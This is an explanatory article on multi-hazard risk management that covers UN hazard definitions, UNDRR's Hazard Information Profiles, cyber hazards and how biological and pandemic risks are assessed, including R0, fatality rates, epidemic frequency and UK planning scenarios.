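# Multi-hazard risk management for biological, environmental and technological hazards, including frontier technologies

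## What counts as a hazard and how risk is defined

Multi-hazard risk management is the practice of identifying, assessing and preparing for many kinds of hazard within one framework, including how one hazard can trigger or worsen another. Governments are the main practitioners, and many compile a national risk assessment, a structured comparison of serious risks to the country such as floods, pandemics, industrial accidents and cyber attacks. Much of the vocabulary comes from international bodies, especially the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which has also tried to list everything the word "hazard" should cover.

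Multi-hazard risk management grew out of work on natural disasters. Analysts can use long historical records of floods and earthquakes to estimate how often they will occur. Epidemics, aquifers that slowly turn salty and failing power grids call for other methods. Frontier technologies, meaning the most capable AI systems and advanced engineered biology, are harder still to assess because the worst harms people fear from them have little or no historical record. Comparing such different hazards requires a common set of terms.

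### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity and risk

A failed valve on a storage tank could release ammonia, a toxic gas that industry uses in fertiliser and refrigeration. In an empty desert, the gas would drift and thin out without hurting anyone, but a leak of the same size upwind of a housing estate could kill people in their sleep.

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), the source of the standard definitions, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or other health effects, property damage, social and economic disruption or environmental degradation. Because of the word "may", a danger counts as a hazard even before it has harmed anyone.

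Exposure means the people, property, systems and ecosystems that the hazard could reach. The town has plenty of it and the desert has almost none. According to the *Exposure* page on PreventionWeb, UNDRR's online reference site, a hazard in an area of no exposure brings no risk. The official UN definition is a little narrower than the one used here, because it mentions only people and "tangible human assets". Under that definition, the desert leak would involve no exposure even if it poisoned the only spring for miles around. Because the definition of hazard includes environmental degradation, it makes more sense to count ecosystems as well.

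The same hazard can do very different amounts of harm in two towns with the same number of residents. UNDRR's *Definition* (2017) of vulnerability covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person, a community, an asset or a system more susceptible to a hazard's effects. In the ammonia case these might include draughty houses, a care home full of people with weak lungs, or a large group of residents who cannot read the safety leaflet. Capacity reduces the harm and consists of the strengths and resources a community uses to manage the danger, such as a siren, a fire crew with breathing apparatus and a hospital that has practised for gas casualties. The UN definitions separate vulnerability from capacity, but the two can overlap. An assessor could record an untrained fire brigade as either a vulnerability or a lack of capacity, and should take care not to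 count it twice.

Risk is the potential for loss that results from all four. The UN working group described disaster risk as a potential loss over a specific period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". In symbols:

R = f(H, E, V, C)

The definition does not specify the function f, and different fields use different versions. A simple version for the ammonia tank multiplies three numbers. Suppose engineers expect a leak of this size once in a hundred years, 2,000 people live within reach of the gas, and one in twenty of them would need hospital treatment if the leak came without warning. The expected toll is then 0.01 × 2,000 × 0.05, or one hospital case a year. If a siren and regular drills cut the share needing treatment to one in a hundred, the expected toll falls to 0.2 cases a year. For a tank in the desert, with nobody within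 reach of the gas, it is zero.

An average of one case a year is not enough for a planner deciding how many hospital beds to keep ready. The planner needs to know that with this tank, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year a hundred people arrive at the hospital on the same night. The calculation also depends on a defensible figure for how often such valves fail. The UN experts acknowledged that many potential losses are difficult to quantify, but said that an assessor who knows the hazards and the population can map disaster risk "in broad terms at least".

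A disaster is the serious disruption of a community or society that results when a hazardous event meets exposure, vulnerability and limited capacity. The desert leak is therefore a hazardous event but not a disaster. The term "emergency" also covers events that do not seriously disrupt a community. Residual risk is the risk that remains after effective measures are in place, which is why a town with a well-run chemical plant still pays for a fire service.

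The UN terminology also classifies disasters by speed of onset. Sudden-onset disasters include earthquakes, chemical explosions and failures of critical infrastructure. Slow-onset disasters emerge gradually, and the working group's examples are drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease, although many emergency planners would call a fast-moving epidemic sudden-onset. This distinction is similar, but not identical, to the one between acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, and chronic risks, which cause harm continuously over years.

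### How disaster policy widened

In December 1989 the General Assembly launched the International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction, the UN's main disaster programme of the 1990s. A UN draft of its framework of action listed earthquakes, windstorms, tsunamis, floods, landslides, volcanic eruptions, wildfires, grasshopper and locust infestations, drought and desertification, and "other calamities of natural origin". An ammonia leak would have fallen outside the programme. Some of the listed hazards were not purely natural, however. Locust swarms are now classified as a biological hazard, and people contribute to desertification by the way they farm and graze dry land.

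Governments met at Yokohama in May 1994 to review the first half of the International Decade for Natural Disaster Reduction. The United Nations' *Report of the World Conference on Natural Disaster Reduction* (1994) records their view that experience had shown the need to extend disaster reduction to environmental and technological disasters and how these interrelate with natural ones, "although not a part of the mandate of the Decade". They added the label "Na-Techs", apparently for the whole group. Specialists now use "Natech" more narrowly, for a technological accident that a natural hazard triggers, as when an earthquake cracks an ammonia tank.

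The Yokohama text states that natural phenomena are mostly beyond human control, while vulnerability is generally a result of human activity. It applies this argument only to natural hazards, but the argument could also apply to others. If much of the risk comes from where people build and how well they prepare, the origin of the hazard matters less than the title of the Decade implied. Sirens, drills and hospital beds, for example, are useful in a gas release whether a faulty valve or an earthquake caused it.

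The wider scope became formal policy in the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which UN member states adopted in March 2015 to guide their work until 2030. Paragraph 15 applies the framework to small and large, frequent and infrequent, sudden and slow disasters caused by natural or "man-made" hazards, and to "related environmental, technological and biological hazards and risks". The inclusion of "man-made" hazards leaves little room to read "related" narrowly, for example by counting a factory explosion only when a flood or an earthquake caused it. In a guide to man-made and technological hazards, UNDRR says the paragraph leaves "no doubt" that countries must deal with hazards comprehensively.

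Paragraph 15 also determines which disasters countries count. The Sendai Framework has seven global targets, including lower disaster mortality and smaller economic losses relative to world output. The 2016 working group applied the scope of paragraph 15 to its indicators for these targets. Deaths in a chemical explosion therefore belong in the same national total as deaths in a flood.

At a meeting in 2018, it became clear that member states were still reporting mostly on natural hazards, according to Virginia Murray's foreword to UNDRR's *Hazard Definition & Classification Review* (2020). Part of the problem was that no agreed list of hazards existed for the wider scope, even though another paragraph of the Sendai Framework called on countries to assess their exposure and vulnerability "to all hazards". Murray later chaired the group that drew up a list.

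### Multi-hazard and all-hazards

UNDRR's *Definition* of hazard, which reproduces the General Assembly's terminology, defines "multi-hazard" in two parts. The first is "the selection of multiple major hazards that the country faces". The second is the specific contexts in which hazardous events may occur at the same time, in a cascade or cumulatively, taking into account how their effects may interrelate.

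A government can satisfy the first part and neglect the second. For example, it could publish good studies of river flooding and chemical plants in the same volume without assessing whether a flood could reach an ammonia tank. Conversely, a detailed study of how storms trigger landslides can be excellent on interaction but leave out other hazards, such as epidemics.

All-hazards planning starts with consequences rather than with particular hazards. Very different events can leave people without power, fill hospitals with casualties or force an evacuation. A town that has arranged buses, shelters and a way to reach residents who have no car can use them for a gas leak, a flood or a wildfire, without having to predict which will happen. In its account of the 2025 revision of its hazard list, UNDRR (2025) recommends that national and local planners build their arrangements around such "common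 consequences", and gives evacuation as an example.

Using the same arrangements for different hazards has limits. Evacuation is right for a flood, but people may be safer indoors with the windows shut during a toxic cloud. A flood that damages a chemical tank can also cut off a town's evacuation route. UNDRR therefore also recommends that planners adapt shared arrangements to variations in effects and to possible cascades. Multi-hazard assessment provides the knowledge needed to do this, so the two approaches work best together.

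The terms are easy to confuse because UN documents also use "all hazards" to mean that many types of hazard are covered. UNDRR writes that the Sendai Framework takes an "all-hazard approach", meaning that it covers both natural and human-made hazards. When emergency planners use almost the same phrase, they usually mean preparing for the consequences that different hazards share.

### The Hazard Information Profiles

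In May 2019, UNDRR and the International Science Council (ISC), which brings together scientific unions and academies, set up a group of experts to identify the hazards the Sendai Framework should cover. The group collected entries from existing glossaries and consulted more than 500 experts. Its 2020 report listed 302 hazards, and a 2021 supplement described them in short standard entries called Hazard Information Profiles.

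Since almost anything can cause harm to somebody, the group needed a way to stop. It admitted a hazard only if it met all three of these tests:

- it has the potential to affect a community;
- it has measurable components in space and time;
- proactive and reactive measures against it are available.

An ammonia leak easily meets all three tests. The gas can injure a whole neighbourhood, instruments can trace how far the cloud spreads and how long it lasts, and people can maintain valves beforehand and treat casualties afterwards. The third test is the least obvious because it concerns what people can do about a hazard as well as the hazard itself. Taken literally, it would exclude any danger that people have no measures against, however serious. That is reasonable for a catalogue meant to support risk reduction, but it means that something missing from the list is not necessarily safe.

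The group also deliberately excluded complex human activities and processes where it could not easily identify a single hazard or a limited set of hazards. It left out compound and cascading hazards, so storms and landslides have separate entries but there is no entry for a storm that causes a landslide. It also left out the underlying drivers of disaster risk, giving climate change as an example, so the list includes heatwaves but not the warming that makes them more frequent.

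The limits on what counts as a hazard are hard to apply consistently. The General Assembly's terminology excludes armed conflict from the term "hazard". It also suggests that soil degradation, deforestation, loss of biodiversity, salinisation and sea-level rise may be drivers of hazard and risk more than hazards. Yet the current list has profiles for both international and non-international armed conflict, and for each of those five environmental processes. There are good reasons to include them, as ministries that manage coasts or soils also need standard terms. But their inclusion shows that the experts used their own judgement as well as the tests to decide what to list. UNDRR described the 2020 list as "not a definitive list" and presented it as a baseline from which each country could choose what mattered in its own setting.

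UNDRR and the ISC began a revision in 2023. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) reports that 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part and identified 281 hazards in eight types. The counts below come from PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025), which lists every hazard by name.

| Hazard type | Number of profiles | Examples |
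|---|---|---|
| Meteorological and hydrological | 53 | Drought, heatwave, tsunami |
| Extraterrestrial | 10 | Solar flares, space debris |
| Geological | 25 | Earthquake, sinkhole |
| Environmental | 24 | Wildfires, ocean acidification |
| Chemical | 27 | Ammonia, asbestos, pesticides |
| Biological | 83 | Cholera, pandemic influenza, locust upsurge |
| Technological | 50 | Dam failure, power outage, malware |
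| Societal | 9 | Civil unrest, financial shock |
| **Total** | **281** | |

The final report and the online reference both give a total of 281. Some copies of the report give 282, but these are preliminary versions from May 2025, marked "Corrections Pending".

The weather, water and earth hazards that dominated the Decade of the 1990s now make up 78 of the 281 entries, fewer than the biological hazards alone. This is a fair sign of how far the official scope has moved, but the totals are a poor guide to where the danger lies because they depend heavily on how finely each team of experts divided its subject. The biological team gave separate profiles to 45 specific infectious diseases, from anthrax to Zika. Other teams merged entries. The original list had four tsunami profiles, separated by cause, such as an earthquake or a volcano. The revisers combined them into one, reasoning that a tsunami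 has the same characteristics and impacts whatever its cause.

UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) uses "chapeau" profiles for subjects with too many members to list. Each gives general information about a family of similar hazards, including those without their own entry. Geologists distinguish at least 19 kinds of landslide, for instance, and there are far more dangerous chemicals. The chemists who worked on the revision chose which substances to profile individually partly by the scale and frequency of past accidents. Ammonium nitrate has its own profile because of the number and size of the explosions it has caused. Phosphine, whose accidents tend to be much smaller, now comes under the chapeau for toxic gases. This rule is sensible for chemicals with a long industrial history, but it favours hazards that have already done damage.

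### What a profile contains

Each profile opens with a scientifically sound definition in common international use, followed by any synonyms. It then gives a fuller scientific description, any recognised unit of measurement or numerical limit, and any relevant UN convention or treaty. Further sections cover the hazard's drivers, its effects and how people manage it. The profile ends with references and the name of the coordinating agency, if there is one. For example, the primary reference in the PreventionWeb profile for Natech accidents is a study of oil, chemical and radiological releases in the United States during the 1980s. The profile describes how natural hazards can start fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that process, store or transport dangerous substances.

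Every profile also has a code. Ammonia is CH0301, where CH stands for chemical, 03 for the cluster of toxic gases and 01 for ammonia itself. The codes are useful because a single accident can belong under several headings. The leak at the edge of the town involves ammonia (CH0301) and is an instance of leaks and spills (TL0301). If an earthquake broke the tank, it is also a Natech accident (TL0309). If two neighbouring countries each record only one of the three codes and choose different ones, their statistics will not match. The profiles give countries a shared set of codes, but the countries still have to agree on how to use them.

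The 2025 revision added two sections. The first, on multi-hazard context, has a small diagram for each hazard, with the hazards that can trigger it above and those it can trigger below. This partly makes up for the exclusion of cascades from the list, but it covers only triggering. UNDRR acknowledged that the diagrams are highly simplified and leave out unrelated hazards that happen to coincide. The second section covers monitoring. Users had asked for details of early warning systems, but the revisers found that these vary too much between countries to describe accurately and usefully in a short entry. The section instead gives the agencies that usually monitor each hazard and the methods they use. It contains little on most societal hazards because the experts found no clear signs for anticipating their short-term triggers, except for financial shock.

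Governments use the profiles. In the Maldives, officials and other groups matched local names for hazards to the standard terms, then reviewed the hazards of concern against disaster statistics and projections. The results informed the national disaster risk reduction strategy for 2024–2030. In a 2023 survey, more than 88 per cent of the 154 respondents called the content useful. The survey went out through the networks of UNDRR, the ISC and their partners, so the result is weak evidence of how officials who have never opened a profile would view the content.

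Risk depends on exposure and vulnerability as much as on hazard, but UNDRR notes that nobody has done comparable work to standardise those two. This is a larger gap than those within the hazard list. Two countries can now agree on what an ammonia leak is and still measure the people in its path, and their chances of being harmed, quite differently.

### Cyber hazards and artificial intelligence

The technological profiles include a cluster on cyber hazards, which the revisers reorganised more thoroughly than most. The earlier list had eight. Three of them survived in updated form: malware, data breach and cyberbullying. The other five dealt with misconfigured software, non-conformity and interoperability, data security, outages and breaches of personal information, and the "internet of things", meaning everyday devices with a network connection. In their place the revisers wrote four new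 profiles:

- advanced persistent threat, in which a skilled intruder stays hidden inside a network for a long time;
- denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system until legitimate users cannot reach it;
- supply chain attack, in which an attacker gets in through a supplier's product or service;
- social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access, typically by phishing.

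The cluster therefore has seven profiles. Several of the old titles described faults that could arise without an attacker, such as misconfigured software, but all four new titles name methods of attack. A faulty update that accidentally stops hospital computers now does not clearly fit any of the cyber hazards, although its effects could still fall under critical infrastructure failure, which has a profile in another cluster.

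Artificial intelligence has no profile of its own and appears in none of the 281 titles. Engineered pathogens have no separate entry either, and the nearest title is the broad "biological agents". An official could file a phishing campaign that criminals ran with an AI system under social engineering, based on the method of attack, but the list has no heading for harm that originates in the behaviour of the AI system itself. The new numbering leaves room for additions within each cluster, and UNDRR has recommended that future reviews examine some categories in more depth to identify emerging hazards.

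## How biological hazards are assessed

Biological hazards are the largest group in UNDRR's list. A pathogen, meaning a virus, bacterium or other organism that causes disease, multiplies in the people it infects, and each of them can pass it on, whereas a leaking ammonia tank holds a fixed amount of gas, which thins out as it drifts. This difference affects every step of the assessment. The eventual harm from a pathogen depends much less on the initial amount than on how people live, mix and react.

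Assessors need to know what the pathogen is, how far it would spread, how many people it would kill, how often such events happen and whether health services could cope. They can look up most of the answers for a familiar disease such as measles, but for a new one they have to start with figures for the most closely related pathogens and correct them as cases are reported.

### Characterising the pathogen

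Assessors start with the route of transmission, because it determines which countermeasures can work. Masks, for example, help against a virus that spreads through the air but not against one that mosquitoes carry. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) distinguishes five routes: respiratory, blood and sexual contact, touch, food and water, and carriers such as mosquitoes and ticks. Its main pandemic scenario is a respiratory disease, because experts judge from the pandemics since 1900 that this is the most likely cause of the next one. HIV, which spreads through blood and sex and still has no vaccine, is an exception to that pattern.

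Timing matters almost as much as route, especially whether people can pass on the infection before they feel ill. In the register's scenario for a smaller outbreak of a new disease, travellers bring a respiratory virus from abroad, up to 2,000 people catch it and up to a quarter of them die. Officials trace, isolate or monitor up to 200,000 contacts, about a hundred for each case, and the outbreak ends within two to six months. These measures work in the scenario because symptoms appear before people become infectious, or at the same time, so officials can identify infectious people by their symptoms. People without symptoms spread much of COVID-19, and contact tracers in most countries could not keep up.

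Assessors also ask whether anyone is already immune, whether tests, vaccines and drugs exist, and whether the pathogen lives in animals. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)*, the UK Health Security Agency's first comparison of health threats, published in June 2026, estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of emerging infections come from animals. Assessing human disease therefore includes surveillance of farms and wildlife.

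### How far it spreads

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person would infect in a population with no immunity and no control measures. In a simple model, if someone meets ten people a day, has a 4 per cent chance of infecting each of them and stays infectious for five days, R0 is 10 × 0.04 × 5, or 2. R0 depends on the society as well as the pathogen, because people in crowded housing meet more people. The effective reproduction number is the equivalent figure once some people are immune or have changed their behaviour. Cases grow while it is above 1 and decline when it falls below 1.

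R0 also gives a rough estimate of how many people an uncontrolled epidemic would infect in total. Let z be the share of the population that eventually catches the disease. If each infected person makes R0 potentially infectious contacts at random, the average person receives R0 × z of them over the whole epidemic. The probability of receiving none, when contacts fall at random, is exp(−R0 z). The people who receive none are the ones who escape, and they make up 1 − z of the population. Therefore:

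z = 1 − exp(−R0 z)

The equation has no simple solution, but repeated substitution solves it quickly. For R0 = 2, a first guess of 0.5 gives 0.63 on the right-hand side. Putting 0.63 back in gives 0.72, then 0.76, then 0.78, and the values settle at 0.797, which means about 80 per cent of the population would catch the disease.

| R0 | Share immune at which cases start to fall | Share eventually infected |
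|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

The middle column is 1 − 1/R0, often called the herd immunity threshold. The final share is higher because many people are still infectious when the epidemic passes the threshold, and they keep infecting others as the epidemic declines.

The equation assumes that:

- everyone is susceptible at the start, apart from a few first cases;
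- everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else;
- nobody changes their behaviour and no government intervenes;
- people who recover stay immune until the epidemic is over;
- births, migration and deaths from other causes are too few to matter.

None of these assumptions holds exactly. People mix mostly with family, colleagues and classmates, which usually lowers the total number of people infected, because the infection runs out of new people in the busiest groups while other groups remain untouched. Fear of the disease also lowers the total. Fading immunity can raise the number of infections over several years, because people can catch the disease again. The 80 per cent figure best describes what would happen if a population did nothing, which no population has done against a lethal disease.

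An average also hides how much patients differ in the number of people they infect. In the SARS outbreak of 2003, most patients infected nobody and a few infected dozens. A disease with this pattern often dies out by chance after it arrives in a country, but it can spread rapidly if one of the first patients infects many people.

For vaccination, the herd immunity threshold matters more than the final size of an outbreak. Researchers commonly put the R0 of measles between 12 and 18, which gives a threshold of 92 to 94 per cent. Because the threshold is so high and the vaccine does not protect quite everyone, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends 95 per cent coverage. UK coverage has been below that level and declining for about a decade. England had 2,911 confirmed measles cases in 2024, and UKHSA's worst-case scenario is around 160,000 cases in a year.

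### How severe it is

People often confuse two commonly used measures, the infection fatality rate and the case fatality rate. The infection fatality rate is deaths divided by all infections, including undetected ones. The case fatality rate is deaths divided by cases, and a "case" may mean someone with symptoms or someone with a positive test. Suppose that 1,000 people catch a virus, 600 develop symptoms, 300 test positive and six die. The infection fatality rate is 0.6 per cent, while the case fatality rate is 1 per cent of those with symptoms or 2 per cent of those with a positive test.

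Two errors distort estimates of the fatality rate early in an outbreak. Doctors find the sickest patients first, which makes the disease look deadlier than it is, but deaths lag behind infections, which makes it look milder. For example, if cases double every week and patients who die do so three weeks after diagnosis, today's deaths come from a group one-eighth the size of today's case count. Dividing today's deaths by today's cases therefore understates the fatality rate eightfold.

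The best-known number in UK pandemic planning comes from a short calculation of this kind. The 2023 register assumes that half the population falls ill over the course of a respiratory pandemic, that 4 per cent of those with symptoms need hospital care and that 2.5 per cent die. With a population of 67 million:

- people who fall ill: 67 million × 0.5 = 33.5 million;
- people who need hospital treatment: 33.5 million × 0.04 = 1.34 million;
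- people who die: 33.5 million × 0.025 = 837,500.

The register rounds the last figure and describes the pandemic as "possibly resulting in up to 840,000 deaths". "Up to" suggests a ceiling, but 840,000 is the result of the assumptions, and a slightly deadlier disease would exceed it. An internal government assessment that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released has the more accurate wording "approximately 840,000 deaths". The 2.5 per cent fatality rate applies to people who fall ill, so the rate among everyone infected would be lower if some infections cause no symptoms. If R0 were 2 and 80 per cent of the population caught the disease, about five in eight of them would need to develop symptoms to match the register's 33.5 million symptomatic cases.

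The register also specifies that the pandemic is "unmitigated", meaning that it does not assume government measures or changes in behaviour will reduce transmission. The scenario therefore describes the harm that planners have to prevent. COVID-19 killed over 200,000 people in the UK despite lockdowns and vaccines. The UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the opening part of its new pandemic strategy, also calls the scenario "unmitigated" but states that it "projects" 840,000 deaths, which makes it sound like a forecast.

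The ratios predate COVID-19. An earlier influenza scenario among the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's documents had up to half the population with symptoms and up to 750,000 deaths, the same percentages applied to a population of 60 million. The government has since broadened the scenario beyond influenza, but population growth is enough to explain the whole increase in the scenario's death toll.

### How often epidemics occur

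Researchers estimate how often severe pandemics occur by counting past ones, because they cannot run an experiment to find out. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) presents one of the largest records, with 476 epidemics since 1600. Its main curve uses only the 395 that occurred up to 1945, because vaccines and drugs cut short many later ones. Death tolls survive for 182 of those 395. Another 108 are known to have killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and for the remaining 105 historians know little more than the dates.

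The researchers defined an epidemic's intensity, i, as its deaths divided by the world population at the time and by its duration in years. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed an estimated 32 million people, which works out at 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. They then plotted an exceedance curve, which gives the share of epidemics at or above each level of intensity. A standard formula for extreme events, the generalised Pareto distribution, fitted the points well:

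H(i) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.40)

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above a minimum intensity of 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year in today's population. At an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand per year, the formula gives about 0.0035, so roughly one epidemic in 285 would match the 1918 influenza pandemic. The curve falls slowly, so at the upper end an epidemic ten times as intense as another is only about five times as rare.

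To convert H(i), the share of epidemics that reach intensity i, into a yearly probability, the researchers needed the number of epidemics that start each year. This number varied widely over the centuries, with a maximum of 12, so they used only the years 2000 to 2019 to estimate today's risk. In a year with n epidemics, the probability that all of them stay below intensity i is (1 − H(i)) to the power n. Averaging this over the 20 years and subtracting the result from 1 gives the yearly probability of at least one epidemic that severe. As a rough check, one new epidemic every three years, each with a 0.35 per cent chance of matching the 1918 pandemic, gives a yearly probability of about 0.12 per cent. This is close to the published figure of 0.114 per cent, or once in 877 years on average.

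*Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, published in March 2023, gives intervals more than twice as long as those in the original paper. Many people still quote the older, more alarming numbers.

| Event | Original estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of 1918 influenza | Once in 400 years | Once in 877 years |
| Intensity of COVID-19 as it happened | Once in 59 years | Once in 129 years |
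| Intensity of COVID-19 without control measures | Once in 209 years | Once in 523 years |
| Chance of uncontrolled COVID-19 intensity in a 100-year life | 38% | 17% |

The summary box of the corrected article still contains the figure of 38 per cent. The estimate for uncontrolled COVID-19 is also based on the assumption that deaths would have been eight times higher, the upper end of what modelling suggested for some countries.

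The narrow ranges around these estimates, such as 730 to 1,081 years for a repeat of 1918, come from randomly raising or lowering each historical observation by up to 50 per cent. They do not account for the possibility that the old curve no longer applies in a world with antibiotics, intensive care and air travel. The rate at which new diseases emerge could also change. If it tripled, which the researchers consider consistent with recent trends, the interval for a 1918-like epidemic would fall to 292 years.

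Another approach is to simulate thousands of possible outbreaks on a computer and average the deaths. The Center for Global Development's *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* uses this method to estimate an average of 2.5 million deaths a year worldwide from respiratory pandemics. Most years would have far fewer and a few would have tens of millions. Such averages help in deciding how much to spend on prevention, but the largest events dominate them. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, a 2025 critique, notes that the 1918 pandemic alone raises one widely cited historical average almost tenfold, to 3.3 million deaths a year. The problem is more extreme for the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted, which falls so slowly that its average is infinite unless the analyst caps deaths at the world's population. The chance of exceeding a given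 severity is therefore a more reliable measure for planners than an annual average.

These estimates can also be used to check the official UK likelihood. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a pandemic that gives up to half the population symptoms at 5 to 25 per cent within five years. The register's scenario has 840,000 deaths over two years, or about six per thousand people per year, which is slightly above the global intensity of 1918. An interval of 877 years implies a chance of only about 0.6 per cent in five years, though the comparison is imperfect because a pandemic can hit one country much harder than the world as a whole. The UK has faced six major pandemics since the start of the twentieth century, according to the UK government's strategy. That rate gives about a 21 per cent chance of another within five years, so the official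 rating looks reasonable for a pandemic of some kind but high for one as deadly as the scenario.

### Whether a country could cope

The same outbreak kills more people once hospitals are full. In UKHSA's influenza scenario, which uses the register's 33.5 million symptomatic cases, a quarter of hospital patients, or 335,000 people, would need the highest level of critical care. If they arrived evenly over the scenario's two years and each stayed ten days, they would occupy about 4,600 critical care beds every day. Pandemics come in waves, so the peak would be several times higher, and some staff would be ill.

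Hospital beds are fairly easy to count, but laboratories, stockpiles, surveillance and the ability to make decisions quickly are harder to measure. Before 2020, two scoring systems tried to combine them. In WHO's Joint External Evaluation, a team of domestic and foreign experts scores a country's capacities from 1 to 5. The *Global Health Security Index* (2019), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit, used public information to give 195 countries scores out of 100. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand scored 54.0.

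COVID-19 then killed people in the two top-ranked countries at many times New Zealand's rate. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) tested the scores on 177 countries up to September 2021. After adjusting for differences such as age and wealth, they found no meaningful association between the preparedness indices and either infection rates or infection fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another did have fewer infections, but trusting societies differ from others in many ways, so it is far from certain that trust was the cause. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 40 per cent.

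Defenders of the scores argue that official counts can make the best-prepared countries look worst, because countries with good laboratories find more of their cases and record more of their deaths. They also point out that rich, high-scoring countries have older populations, whom COVID-19 was far more likely to kill. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for both problems by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusting for age. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality, although the United States still did much worse than its score suggested. Some of the researchers had helped to develop the index, but their corrections are sensible.

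Another defence of the index is that it measured tools and could not measure whether leaders would use them. This is fair, but much of the criticism still stands, because planners want to know what will happen in a real emergency. Geography also complicates comparisons between countries, since a remote island can close its borders more effectively than a country with busy land crossings. The two large studies reached different results mainly because they measured the outcome differently, and together they support a modest use of the scores. A low score for laboratories is a good reason to build more of them, but a high total score does not justify lowering the estimated impact of a pandemic.

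### WHO's tools and the duty to notify

WHO has one method for assessing events that have already started and another for planning ahead. Its manual *Rapid Risk Assessment of Acute Public Health Events* (2012) is for the first days of an outbreak, when officials must make decisions before they have good data. A team begins with a specific question, such as how likely the disease is to spread beyond one district in the next month. It then assesses the hazard (what the pathogen is and does), the exposure (who could come into contact with it) and the context, such as vaccination coverage and the state of the roads. The team combines likelihood and consequences into one of four levels of risk, from low to very high, and records how confident it is. It repeats the assessment as information arrives. An early assessment can turn out wrong even if it is done well, so the confidence rating matters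 as much as the risk level.

The *Strategic Toolkit for Assessing Risks* (2021), or STAR, is for governments that want to rank their hazards before an emergency. Officials from health, agriculture, environment and other ministries meet in a workshop, list the hazards and describe a scenario for each that would require a national response. They judge each scenario's likelihood from past frequency and season. They assess its impact by scoring severity, vulnerability and coping capacity separately, which follows the UN definition of risk quite closely. The results include a calendar of the months in which each hazard is most likely, so that a ministry can, for example, stock cholera supplies before the rains. STAR suits countries with little data because it relies on participants' judgement, but this also means that different groups could rank the same hazards differently.

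A country must also decide when to tell the rest of the world. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on the international spread of disease, deal with this in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, wild-type polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notification. For other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
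- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of the questions is "yes". It has 48 hours to assess the event after learning of it, and must then notify WHO within 24 hours. The threshold is deliberately low. In one of UKHSA's scenarios, chocolate contaminated with salmonella at a factory abroad makes hundreds of people in the UK ill and kills a few elderly people. Although this is far from a pandemic, it would probably qualify on the last two questions alone, because the chocolate crosses borders and other countries might ban it. Under the fourth question, expected trade restrictions count towards the duty to report, but they also give a government a financial reason to delay.

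After WHO is notified of an event, its Director-General takes advice from an expert committee and decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". In June 2024, governments adopted amendments that added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". This applies to a communicable disease that needs a coordinated international response and that is, or is at high risk of, spreading widely between countries, overwhelming health systems and causing substantial social and economic disruption. The amendments took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025, though the United States had rejected them.

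The separate Pandemic Agreement has made less progress. WHO's member states adopted it on 20 May 2025 as a legally binding instrument, but without the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The annex is meant to ensure that countries quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and receive fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. Countries can sign and ratify the agreement only after the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, according to *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (May 2026) reported that governments had missed their first deadline and extended the talks. They now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize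 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (November 2026).

Part of the difficulty in assessing biological hazards is deciding which pathogens could cause a pandemic. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". The draft covered any pathogen that could keep spreading from person to person and set off a pandemic emergency. Nobody can be sure which animal viruses meet that description until one of them starts spreading this way.

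### The UK Health Security Risk Assessment

UKHSA's assessment (2025 edition) combines most of these steps for a single country. Analysts and outside experts wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version they considered plausible, for each of 22 risks. They scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on both its likelihood over five years and its impact, and gave both scores a confidence rating. The impact score averages measures of direct harm to health, pressure on health and social care, and wider social and economic damage. For many of the risks, the analysts also judged whether groups such as prisoners, care home residents and the poorest fifth of the population would suffer disproportionately.

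| Scenario | Illustrative outcome | UKHSA's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | 33.5 million ill over two years; £1.9 trillion cost | One of the two greatest risks |
| New coronavirus pandemic | 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year | One of the two greatest risks |
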